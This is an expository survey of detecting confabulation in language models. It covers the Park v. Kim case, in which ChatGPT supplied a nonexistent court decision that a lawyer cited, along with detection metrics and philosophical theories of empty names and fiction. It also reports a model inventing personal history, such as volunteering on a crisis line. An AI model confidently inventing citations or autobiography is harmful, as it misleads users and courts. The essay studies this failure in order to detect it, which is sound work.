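# Detecting confabulation in language models without an external referent

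## What confabulation is and how a referent can be missing

In the study of large language models, a confabulation is a specific, confidently worded claim that a model produces without information that supports it. The claim may be about a book nobody wrote, or about the model's own reasons for an earlier answer. Confabulations read as fluently as true statements, so readers seldom detect them by tone. Readers can check a claim by comparing it with its referent, the thing in the world that a name or description picks out, but sometimes the referent doesn't exist or nobody can examine it.

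A New York lawsuit provides a well-documented example. In September 2023 the lawyer Jae S. Lee filed a reply brief for her client Minhye Park, whose case a lower court had dismissed. One of the two decisions the brief cited was *Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services*, for which it gave the year 2014 and a location at volume 114, page 947 of a series of New York appellate reports. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *Park v. Kim* (2024), the appeal judges could not find the case and ordered Park to submit a copy. Lee replied that she could not provide one. She explained that she had searched for a case to support a point about injured workers' compensation that she thought uncontroversial, found none, and asked ChatGPT, which suggested *Bourguignon*. The court concluded that the case does not exist and referred Lee to its Grievance Panel.

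The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings*, a post on a legal blog, counted this as the thirteenth such case its author had seen in a year. Courts still face the problem. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two attorneys in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) over briefs with nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations, and over their lack of candor about where these came from.

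### How a model produces a claim, and how researchers score a detector

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

*T* is the temperature. The lower it is, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. The program draws a token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A number called the random seed determines the draws, so the same question can get a different answer under a different seed. Two common variations are greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities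 add up to at least a chosen share.

The model doesn't look anything up in this loop. After "114 A.D.3d", a page number is by far the most likely continuation, so the model will produce one whether or not a case begins on that page. *Discrete approach to machine learning* (2025) explains confabulation the same way, noting that a convincing false answer may be more probable than a denial. It also treats confabulation as inherent in token-by-token prediction, which goes too far, because training or a line in the prompt can make "I don't know" the more likely continuation.

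A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, and the hidden state at the last layer determines the scores for the next token. Hidden states at earlier layers can carry information that never reaches the output. To look for such information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state *h* and returns a probability, often in the form σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They choose the weights *w* and the offset *b* to fit labeled examples, such as claims marked "true" or "false". Once trained, a probe can classify a new claim without an outside source, but someone usually needed one to label the examples.

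Most detectors, including probes, return a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers usually measure how well the score works with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen confabulation above a randomly chosen sound answer, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for one that scores every confabulation above every sound answer. Suppose three confabulations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The confabulation scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

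AUROC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because it ignores how rare confabulations are. A yes-or-no detector that catches 80 percent of confabulations and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound answers has an AUROC of 0.85. If ten of 1,000 answers are confabulations, it will correctly flag 8 answers and wrongly flag 99.

### The clinical term and its transfer to models

The word comes from medicine. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research, traces it to Korsakoff's nineteenth-century descriptions of amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which seemed to cover a gap in the patient's memory. Michael Kopelman gave the distinction its present form in 1987, after comparing how Korsakoff patients, Alzheimer patients and healthy people recalled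 a story. Provoked confabulations are responses to questions that tax memory. Kopelman thought they might be a normal reaction to a weak memory, since healthy people also produce them after a long enough delay. Spontaneous confabulations occur without a question, and he suggested that they require frontal-lobe dysfunction as well as amnesia.

The word "confabulation" is attractive for language models because it suggests filling gaps, but the evidence that patients confabulate to fill gaps is thin. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 people with severe amnesia. They asked about 15 real things and 15 that do not exist, with fake questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?". On average, healthy controls answered 0.8 of the fake questions, patients who confabulated spontaneously 3.2, and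 the other amnesic patients 1.1, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only five spontaneous confabulators took the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a real effect, and two of the five answered more fake questions than any control. Still, most of the patients answered few or none, unlike a model that supplies a biography for any name it is given.

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) applies Kopelman's types directly to language models. To measure the clinical features, it uses the entropy of the token probabilities (how widely they spread) as a proxy for confident delivery, an elaboration ratio for narrative detail, and the gap between the model's reported and actual confidence for failed self-monitoring. The study applied these measures to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the model reasoned before answering,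 it attempted every question, got 17 percent right and confabulated on 66 percent (29 percent spontaneous and 37 percent provoked). With reasoning switched off, it refused 69 percent of the questions and got 3 percent right.

That contrast is useful because an accuracy score alone would show only an improvement from 3 to 17 percent. The labels are harder to defend. Every answer in the experiment was a reply to a direct question, so all of the confabulations were provoked in the clinical sense. The study calls an answer "spontaneous" if it is confident and elaborate. Schnider and colleagues had already objected to clinicians using the term this way. They called elaborateness an arbitrary criterion and counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient acted on the story. One of their patients walked out of a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although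 her children were adults.

"Hallucination" is still the more common word for these outputs. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, note that "hallucination" suggests sensory experience and "confabulation" does not, though they describe both words as anthropomorphizing analogies from psychiatry. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal *NEJM AI*, also argues, for clinical settings, that the error has nothing to do with perception.

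### Error, lying, bullshit and expressed uncertainty

Much false output is ordinary error. A model that repeats a popular misconception is basing its claim on information, but the information is wrong. A model can also misdescribe something real. According to the Ninth Circuit, one brief in the *Lnu* litigation cited two cases that never existed and attributed quotations to two real opinions that do not contain them. The real opinions are referents, so a reader can check the quotations against them. A claim can also be correct but unsupported. If a model guesses a birth year correctly, it has no more basis for the claim than if it had guessed wrong, but almost every study will count the answer as a success.

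Liars assert what they believe to be false, whereas confabulating patients believe their own explanations, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses. The definition in *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* includes the word "unintentionally", and an older phrase for the condition is "honest lying". *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) applies that phrase to models that answer as though a nonexistent section mentioned in the prompt were real. It suggests that the models may "honestly believe" in the section, but their behavior does not show that they do. Defining confabulation in terms of missing support avoids the disputed question of whether models have beliefs.

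The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Several writers have applied the term to language models, and it partly fits, because the sampling loop above is the same for true and false sentences. But the term is of little use in detection, because it would apply to everything the model writes, including correct answers, and a detector has to tell confabulated answers from the rest.

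Expressed uncertainty is an answer in which the model says it does not know or is not sure. Unlike a confabulation, it warns the reader. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35 percent defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. The confusion affects results, since the detectors that Kim and colleagues tested flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident wrong ones.

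### Two operational definitions

Researchers cannot observe whether a model had information that supports its answer, so they use observable behavior as a proxy. The two most important proxies here identify different answers as confabulations.

Farquhar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The reasoning is that a model should keep giving the same answer if it has real information about the question, and that otherwise its answer will depend on random sampling. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training data was wrong.

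Kim and colleagues start from persistence instead. Their procedure fixes a model and a question with a known correct answer, which they call the gold answer. They then put the question again under a set of test conditions: paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different decoding settings. Each response is correct, or expresses uncertainty, or commits to a wrong answer. If the original response was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

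- semantic illusion, if at least one condition yields the correct answer;
- expressed uncertainty, if none does but at least one yields an admission of doubt;
- confabulation, if every response under every condition is a committed wrong answer.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. If a model's error is a semantic illusion, the relevant knowledge is in the model, but the wording of the question causes the wrong answer. In a confabulation, the knowledge is missing or the model cannot retrieve it.

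The two definitions fit on one grid. The rows show whether the model's answers vary in meaning when someone repeats a question, and the columns show whether it ever gives the right answer under any tested condition.

| | Correct under some condition | Never correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers vary** | Farquhar and colleagues: the wrong answers are confabulations. Kim and colleagues: semantic illusion, if the original answer was wrong | Confabulation under both definitions, unless the model expresses uncertainty |
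| **Answers do not vary** | Farquhar and colleagues: no confabulation. Kim and colleagues: semantic illusion, if the steady answer is wrong and a rephrasing corrects it; otherwise a sound answer | Farquhar and colleagues: no confabulation. Kim and colleagues: confabulation |

The definitions agree on confabulation only in the upper right cell. The lower right contains stable fabrications, which are made-up answers that the model repeats in nearly every sample, and only Kim and colleagues' definition covers them. That cell also contains well-learned misconceptions, for which the model did have information, though it was false, so their definition covers more than fabrication. We can't tell which cell *Bourguignon* belongs in, because the court had only one output and its opinion records no attempt to ask ChatGPT the question again.

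Kim and colleagues' labels also depend on which conditions the experimenter tries. Testing another paraphrase can change a question's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one correct answer is enough to rule out confabulation. They therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach, and report that the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases. The choice of instructions matters far more. On two mid-sized open models, 36 percent of the wrongly answered questions counted as confabulations when all instructions asked for an answer only. Adding one instruction that permitted "I don't know" cut that share to 4 percent and raised expressed uncertainty from 2 to 32 percent. A single correct answer also may not show knowledge. For the median question in the semantic-illusion group, one model answered correctly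 under only 17 percent of the paraphrases and the other under 13 percent, and a few of those correct answers could be luck.

Invented things pose a more basic difficulty because the procedure needs a gold answer. Kim and colleagues used two collections of trivia and factual questions that have one. If the question is what the court held in *Bourguignon*, the only correct answer is that there is no such case, and someone has to search the law reports to establish that before it can be used as the gold answer. A model that gives this answer under one of thirty paraphrases has, by the letter of the definition, suffered a semantic illusion the rest of the time. If it replies instead that it is not familiar with the case, the label is expressed uncertainty, though to a lawyer the two replies would be nearly the same warning. Farquhar and colleagues' definition has half of this problem, since repeated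 sampling can show that an answer is arbitrary but not that it is wrong.

*Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, uses a third definition, the fabrication of facts about unknown entities. This fits *Bourguignon* more naturally, but "unknown" covers both entities that don't exist and entities the model never learned about, and the two need to be distinguished.

### Four ways a referent can be missing

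The phrase "without access to an external referent" covers four situations, and they call for different tests.

*Bourguignon* belongs to the first kind, in which the thing does not exist. Nonexistence can be established with a register complete enough for absence to count as evidence, and published appellate decisions have one. The format of the citation also helps. The blogger anotherpanacea points out in *Denotation Without Answerability* that the invented case came with all the formal marks lawyers use to locate authority. Those marks made it persuasive, but they also let the judges know exactly where to look.

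A thing may also exist where the checker cannot reach it, such as a sealed settlement, a remark at a private meeting, or any document if the detector has no web access. The judges in *Park v. Kim* could not tell this situation from the first when they were unable to locate the case, so they ordered a copy before drawing any conclusion. A failed search justifies only the verdict "unverified". Grounded detection, which compares a claim with something outside the model such as a database or a supplied document, can then go no further. Ungrounded detection, which uses the model's own answers, probabilities or hidden states, can still give evidence about whether the model had support for the claim, but it does not establish whether a claim about the sealed settlement is true.

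In fiction, a missing referent is not an error. If Lee had asked for a courtroom novel, ChatGPT could have invented *Bourguignon* without deceiving anyone, and failing to find the case in the law reports would mean nothing. It is more useful to check the request and the framing of the text to see whether the passage is offered as a story, and then whether it fits the rest of the story. An invented case becomes a problem once someone copies it from the novel into a brief.

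The last situation concerns two easily confused kinds of claim that a model makes about itself. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes a reasoning model that made up autobiographical details on about 40 percent of turns when users shared a personal experience and invited it to respond in kind. It claimed, for example, to have volunteered on a youth crisis line. A language model has no such past, so these claims are false whatever its hidden states contain, and they belong with *Bourguignon*. The second kind is a report about the model's own processing, such as that it was unsure of its last answer or reached a sum by carrying the one. Such a report may or may not match what happened in the network, but there is no outside record to check it against, and asking the model again only yields another report. A test has to measure the hidden states, or change them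 and see whether the report changes as well.

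## What an invented name means when nothing answers to it

The judges in *Park v. Kim* concluded that *Bourguignon* does not exist, and readers understood them even though they were using the name of a nonexistent case. This is puzzling because, if a name simply stands for a thing, an empty name (one with no referent) should contribute nothing to a sentence. Philosophers have given several incompatible explanations. The choice between them matters for detection because they differ on what makes a name empty, and so on where a checker should look.

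Franz Brentano began the modern discussion in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He observed that mental acts are directed at something: anyone who hopes hopes for something, and anyone who searches searches for something. Philosophers call this the intentional object, meaning whatever a thought, dream or sentence is about, whether or not it exists. In an appendix of 1911 Brentano contrasted thinking with ordinary relations. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist. If someone thinks of a house, only the thinker must exist. Lee and the judges could therefore both think about *Bourguignon*, but it takes a further theory to say whether their sentences about it are true. Three sentences bring out the differences:

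- "*Bourguignon* was decided in 2014."
- "*Bourguignon* does not exist."
- "The lawyer cited *Bourguignon*."

Most readers who know the facts would reject the sentence about 2014 and accept the other two. The judges certainly thought that Lee had cited the case, since they referred her to the Grievance Panel for it.

### Four accounts of an empty name

Gottlob Frege, in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), separated a name's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, so it took astronomy to discover that both refer to Venus. A name can also have a sense but no reference, as in Frege's example of Odysseus. Frege took the reference of a whole sentence to be its truth value (true or false) and held that it depends on the references of the parts, so a sentence has no truth value if one of its parts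 has no reference. On this view, "*Bourguignon* was decided in 2014" expresses a thought that anyone can grasp but that is neither true nor false.

But the same rule applies to "*Bourguignon* does not exist", which is plainly true. Frege could answer this because he denied that existence is a property of things. For him, "black swans exist" means that something falls under the concept *black swan*. On this reading, the judges said that nothing falls under the concept of a decision with that title and citation. That is true, but it replaces the name with a description. Frege also held that words in reported speech and thought stand for their usual sense. His followers extend this to verbs such as "seek", and it seems to apply to "cite" too, since people can cite what doesn't exist. If so, the sentence about the lawyer can also be true.

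Bertrand Russell wanted no gaps between true and false. In *On Denoting* (1905) he analyzed descriptions such as "the present King of France" as disguised claims of existence, and he treated names like "Apollo" as short for descriptions. Let B(x) mean that x is a New York appellate decision with the title and citation in Lee's brief, and D(x) that x was decided in 2014. The sentence about 2014 then becomes

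∃x (B(x) ∧ ∀y (B(y) → y = x) ∧ D(x)),

or in words: exactly one thing is such a decision, and it was decided in 2014. Nothing satisfies B, so the sentence is false. "*Bourguignon* does not exist" denies that exactly one thing satisfies B, so it is true.

Russell also noticed that sentences like "*Bourguignon* was not decided in 2014" are ambiguous. This one can mean that the decision exists but has another date, which is false, or that no decision by that name was made in 2014, which is true. A fact-checker who marks "*Bourguignon* was decided in 2014" false and then looks for the right year has confused the second reading with the first.

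Russell's analysis gives the wrong result for "The lawyer cited *Bourguignon*", since it requires that there be a decision for her to have cited. The usual repair is to put the description inside what she claimed, so that the sentence means she represented to the court that there was such a decision, which is true.

Saul Kripke raised a deeper objection in *Naming and Necessity*, which Koch adapts in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. Martha has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. If she then asks whether Obama is still alive, her question is about Obama, although the only thing she associates with the name is false of him. So a name can refer even when the speaker has no accurate description of its bearer. Koch notes that modern descriptivists reply that Martha does have an accurate description, such as "the person my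 informant called 'Obama'". But that description identifies him through earlier uses of the name, which is what Kripke thought mattered.

P. F. Strawson objected to Russell on different grounds in *On Referring* (1950). He argued that someone who says the King of France is wise takes for granted, rather than asserts, that France has a king. If France has no king, the question whether he is wise doesn't arise. Strawson later called this presupposition, and said that one statement presupposes another if the first can be true or false only when the second is true. "*Bourguignon* was decided in 2014" and its denial both presuppose that there is such a case, which explains why a lawyer would naturally reply to either with "There is no such case" rather than "No". "*Bourguignon* does not exist" denies that presupposition and is true, provided it isn't read as describing an object whose existence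 it also presupposes.

But some sentences with empty names seem plainly false, such as "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the King of France". Strawson conceded this in 1964 and suggested that a missing referent blocks a truth value only when the sentence is about that referent. This sentence is about the exhibition, and it is false because none of the visitors was the King of France. The concession doesn't help with "The lawyer cited *Bourguignon*", because if that sentence is about Lee, the same reasoning makes it false. Strawson therefore also needs a special treatment of "cite".

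Alexius Meinong's theory easily accounts for that sentence. In *The Theory of Objects* (1904), he claimed that there are objects of which it is true that there are no such objects. What an object is like does not depend on whether it exists, so the golden mountain is golden although there is no such mountain. *Bourguignon* is then a nonexistent object, and Lee cited it. But it also has the properties in its description, including a decision date in 2014, so the theory makes the fabricated sentence true. Russell objected that by the same reasoning "the existent golden mountain" ought to exist.

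Meinong's defenders reply that an object can have a property in two ways. Meinong's student Ernst Mally suggested the distinction, and Edward Zalta later formalized it. An object encodes the properties in its description and exemplifies those it has in the ordinary way. *Bourguignon* encodes being decided in 2014, but it exemplifies only properties such as being nonexistent and having been cited by Lee. This account gets all three sentences right, but it requires an object for every description that anyone makes up.

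| | "*Bourguignon* was decided in 2014" | "*Bourguignon* does not exist" | "The lawyer cited *Bourguignon*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frege** | No truth value | True if it is about a concept; otherwise no truth value | True if the name stands for its sense; otherwise no truth value |
| **Russell** | False | True | True if the description is part of what she claimed; otherwise false |
| **Strawson** | No truth value | True, as the denial of a presupposition | False if the lawyer is the topic; otherwise no truth value |
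| **Meinong** | True of the object as described; false in the ordinary sense on Zalta's version | True | True |

A data set that labels claims only "true" or "false" in effect follows Russell. Strawson's account suggests a third label, "no such thing", which is more useful to a lawyer because it identifies what went wrong. A lawyer can correct a false date but has to remove the whole citation if the case doesn't exist.

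### Whether a model's words refer at all

All four philosophers were thinking of human speakers. If a model's words never refer, then "Obama" in its output is as empty as *Bourguignon*, and there is no difference between the two names for a detector to find.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares ants whose trails in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a logic student who texts the same sentence after reading it in a short, mistaken article. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, while the ants have said nothing. Luke knows nothing accurate about Peano, so his knowledge can't explain the difference. Externalists such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explain it by the name's history. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back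 to Peano.

Koch divides this theory into two parts. Someone first fixes the reference of a name, either in the presence of the thing or by a description. Others then pick up the name and pass it on, forming a chain. A model was not present when Obama's parents named him, but people in that chain wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the common argument that a model's words cannot refer because it has no experience of the things they name. A model receives only strings of symbols, but the histories of those strings fix what the words refer to, even if the speaker has no access to those histories.

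Kripke held that a name keeps its reference as it passes between speakers only if each new speaker intends to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have the required intention, but they think it must be slight, because children refer successfully without any view about speech communities. Koch assumes that models have no mental states at all and still argues that names in their output refer, because training passes reference on. A system without mental states fails Kripke's condition if the condition requires a positive intention to follow earlier users, but meets it automatically if the condition only excludes a contrary intention, like the aardvark owner's.

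Other theories of meaning support a similar conclusion. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) draws on Gareth Evans, who held that a name's meaning depends partly on a community's practice of using it, and Ruth Millikan, who held that an expression's meaning depends on its history of reproduction. On both theories, a model's output can be meaningful without an intention to communicate.

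Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if their producer has the right intentions, and that models lack these intentions. They support the first claim with an example of ambiguity. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. If she believes it is the animal but everyone else can see it is the equipment, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say her statement was false, so her intention outweighs the more charitable reading, on which it would be true.

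For the second step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from how models work. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about which tokens follow which. Sampling at a temperature above zero can produce contradictory answers to the same question, whereas a person choosing between phrasings is choosing how to express the same thought. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the word has.

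That last claim is true of the vectors that enter the network but not of those in later layers. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the network computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, so "racket" near "tennis" ends up with a different vector from "racket" near "din". The sampling argument also fails under greedy decoding, where the answer to a given prompt stays the same. But a vector that separates two senses of a word is not an intention to communicate one of them, so these corrections don't undermine the core of the second step.

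Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack such intentions but argue that words can have meaning without them. If someone trying to say that cats belong to the family Felidae accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae", the sentence is false rather than meaningless, even though the speaker did not intend to use the word "rats". Similarly, if a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", meant for the doctor's child, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions by acting on it. On their account, a speaker produces a particular word when the speech system selects an item whose history leads back to the coining of that word, and the word then has its conventional meaning. They argue that models also select items with such histories, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

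These examples show that a word's meaning can differ from what the speaker had in mind. They are weaker evidence that words can have meaning when no one had anything in mind, because each example involves a person who had many other intentions while talking or typing. The chess program is the better analogy for a model, although someone who believes that language needs intentions and chess doesn't will reject it.

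Stone and Stojnić also argue that people who criticize hallucinations already assume that the output has meaning. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays, it praised lines she had never written. Her complaint makes sense only if the output was about her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer with what they call ersatz meaning, which readers assign by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text and interpreting it accordingly. On their account, a hallucination is a sentence whose most natural interpretation is false.

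Both camps can therefore check the same sentence against the same records, so detection doesn't depend on settling the debate. *Park v. Kim* also shows that intending to refer to something isn't enough to give a name a referent. Lee, a human author, meant to refer to a decision when she cited *Bourguignon* in her brief. Her use of the name met the condition that Hattiangadi and Schoubye find missing in models, but the name still had no referent.

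### Names that a model coins

The externalist case works best for names that occur in the training text. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how far that case extends. They begin with the view that a model is a cultural technology, like a photocopier, and that its output has only derivative meaning. In a photocopied biography, "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because a causal chain connects the copied name to what the biographer wrote, even if the machine made the copy by accident.

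Models also write new sentences, which photocopiers don't. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the words in a new sentence inherit their meanings from the training text, and that the combination is meaningful if the process that made it is sensitive to whether its input was intelligible, so that it turns sensible text into sensible text and gibberish into gibberish. Modern language models seem to pass this test, unlike a program that draws single words at random. If such a program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would refer or have a meaning, but the combination would be an accident.

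New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. The training text plausibly never uses it as a name for him, though they did not verify this. If it never does, the name has no earlier reference to inherit. They also proposed a task in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts. They expected models to succeed but did not test this systematically.

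They consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the missing reference, and doubt each:

- Raters who gave feedback during training. Models without that training seem able to do the task as well.
- The model's developers. Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and its words would hardly mean something in one case and nothing in the other.
- The person who wrote the prompt. A random process could have generated the same prompt, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer.
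- The reader. This is the most promising option, but a reader can interpret marks left by the wind just as easily.

The simplest remaining explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions.

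Stone and Stojnić reply with the example of a person playing the same game. A friend who has muddled the history writes the "Marion Starlight" description with the politician Paul Barras in mind. Stone and Stojnić hold that the text is still about Robespierre, whatever the friend intended, so the model needs no intention either. The reply is persuasive, but it brings back some of the role for descriptions that Kripke seemed to have removed, because "Marion Starlight" is connected to Robespierre in the friend's text by a description that fits him.

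*Bourguignon* is probably a coined name too, but unlike "Marion Starlight", which appears in text describing a real person, it refers to nothing real. Other parts of the citation, the volume number and the series abbreviation, refer in the ordinary way to a volume that exists. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, the whole citation is intelligible, and so meaningful, even though it has no referent.

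Keith Donnellan showed in *Speaking of Nothing* (1974) how a historical theory of names can describe a name that refers to nothing. If the history of a name *N*, traced backward, ends at an event other than contact with a thing, he said that it ends in a block and that "*N* does not exist" is true. The history of *Bourguignon* goes back from Lee's brief to ChatGPT's answer and, as far as anyone knows, no further.

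### The argument from a name's history

If the historical theory is right, it seems to set a limit on detection:

1. Whether a name has a referent depends on the history of its use.
2. The printed text carries no mark of that history.
3. So reading the text alone cannot settle whether a name is empty.

In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing matter closer to the Sun. Astronomers soon named the supposed planet Vulcan, but it does not exist. Both proposals came from the same respected astronomer and used the same kind of reasoning, so a reader who had only the papers could not have told which name would refer to nothing.

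Suppose a rule *f* returns "empty" or "not empty" for any text *t*. If the same *t* could have come from a history that ends at a real thing or from one that ends in a block, *f* returns the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Refining *f* cannot fix this as long as *t* is its only input.

This rules out certainty, but the text can still provide evidence. If invented citations tend to look different from real ones, a rule based only on the text can have an AUROC well above 0.5, though the advantage would shrink as models got better at imitating real citations. The second premise also has exceptions. "The largest prime number" is empty by logic alone. A citation that dates a decision to a year before the court existed is empty too, though a reader needs to know when the court was founded to recognize this. Even so, reading the text can't show that a consistent, well-formed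 case name has a referent.

A follower of Russell would reject the first premise. If *Bourguignon* abbreviates a description, its history is irrelevant, and the name is empty because nothing fits the description. But the conclusion still holds, because whether something fits the description is also a fact about the world, not the text. A Meinongian would say that the name has an object, but would reach the same conclusion because the text doesn't show whether that object exists.

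The two theories lead to different checks. On a descriptive theory, one searches for something that fits the name, while on a historical theory, one traces where the name came from. Suppose a New York court had issued a decision that matched the title and citation by coincidence, and ChatGPT had never processed any text about it. A search would have found the decision, and the citation would have passed. Kripke would say that the name in ChatGPT's output still did not refer to the decision, because nothing connected the two. The lawyer could have used the citation anyway, so the descriptive check is the right one for her purposes, but someone investigating whether the model had support for its answer needs the historical one.

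Another reply accepts the argument but questions its scope. A detector that can inspect the model has more to work with than the printed text. A name that occurs thousands of times in the training documents may leave traces in the model's weights that an invented name does not. The weights would then hold a partial record of the name's history, which the text leaves out. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since it requires only that models store statistics about sequences of tokens. A later section examines the evidence that such traces exist and that probes can read them.

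The traces could record how widely a name has circulated, which is only the most recent part of its history. Astronomers used the name "Vulcan" for decades, though the planet does not exist. A real but obscure decision may appear in a single document, so a model may treat its name as unfamiliar. Since 2024, the name *Bourguignon* has probably entered the training data of newer models through the many reports about the case, which ChatGPT made up. A detector that took familiarity as a sign of a referent would now accept the name as real.

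## Fiction and dreams as content without an object

A detector that treated familiarity as a sign that a name has a referent would wrongly accept "Sherlock Holmes", because the name occurs in more documents than the names of most real detectives. Holmes never existed, but someone who writes that he lived in Baker Street has not made a mistake. Dreams also have content without an object, since a dreamer can see a house in detail when there is no house. Confabulations resemble fiction and dreams in this way, and philosophers have worked out in some detail how a claim in a story or a dream can be right or wrong.

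### Truth inside a story

Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), explains fiction by comparing it with children's games. Suppose two children playing in a wood agree that every tree stump counts as a bear. Walton calls the stumps props, meaning things that, together with the rules of the game, determine what the players are to imagine. If a thicket hides a stump from both children, their game has a bear in that thicket, though neither of them has imagined one. If they mistake a mossy boulder for a stump and run from it, they are wrong to think there is a bear there in the game. A novel is also a prop on this account, and a claim is true in the novel if the text, read by the usual conventions, prescribes imagining it.

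The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed that statements about characters often contain an unspoken operator, "in the fiction *f*". He analyzed it with possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been:

"In the fiction *f*, A" is true if and only if, among the worlds where someone tells *f* as known fact, A is true in those most like ours.

A second version replaces our world with the world as the story's original community believed it to be.

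The operator explains how "Holmes lived in Oxford Street" can be wrong, taken as a claim about his address while he shared rooms with Watson. Without the operator, both this sentence and "Holmes lived in Baker Street" are false on Russell's theory and have no truth value on Frege's, so neither theory separates the mistake from the correct answer. With the operator, Baker Street is right and Oxford Street is wrong, because Holmes and Watson live at 221B Baker Street in the worlds where someone tells Conan Doyle's stories as known fact. A model that answers "Oxford Street" has therefore made an error that anyone can catch by checking the stories, even though Holmes never existed.

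Sometimes the standard leaves a question open. Conan Doyle never gives Inspector Lestrade's blood type, and the relevant worlds differ on it, so neither "Lestrade had type A blood" nor its denial is true in the stories:

not (in *f*, A) and not (in *f*, not-A).

A model that answers "type A" has confabulated about fiction. The correct answer is that the stories don't settle the matter, which is different from "I don't know."

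A text can also settle questions that its author never mentions. A map of London shows that Holmes lived nearer to Paddington station than to Waterloo. Walton calls the rule behind this inference the Reality Principle. *Fictional truth*, a chapter defending it, gives his formula: if p₁ … pₙ are the primary truths of a fiction, then q is true in it if and only if q would be true if p₁ … pₙ were true. Philosophers have found many counterexamples. If a tale comes from people who believed the earth was flat, the principle makes the earth round in the tale, though its tellers and listeners imagined sailors falling off the edge. Lewis's second version avoids this result. Checking a claim about a story may therefore require a map as well as the text, and some knowledge of what its first readers believed.

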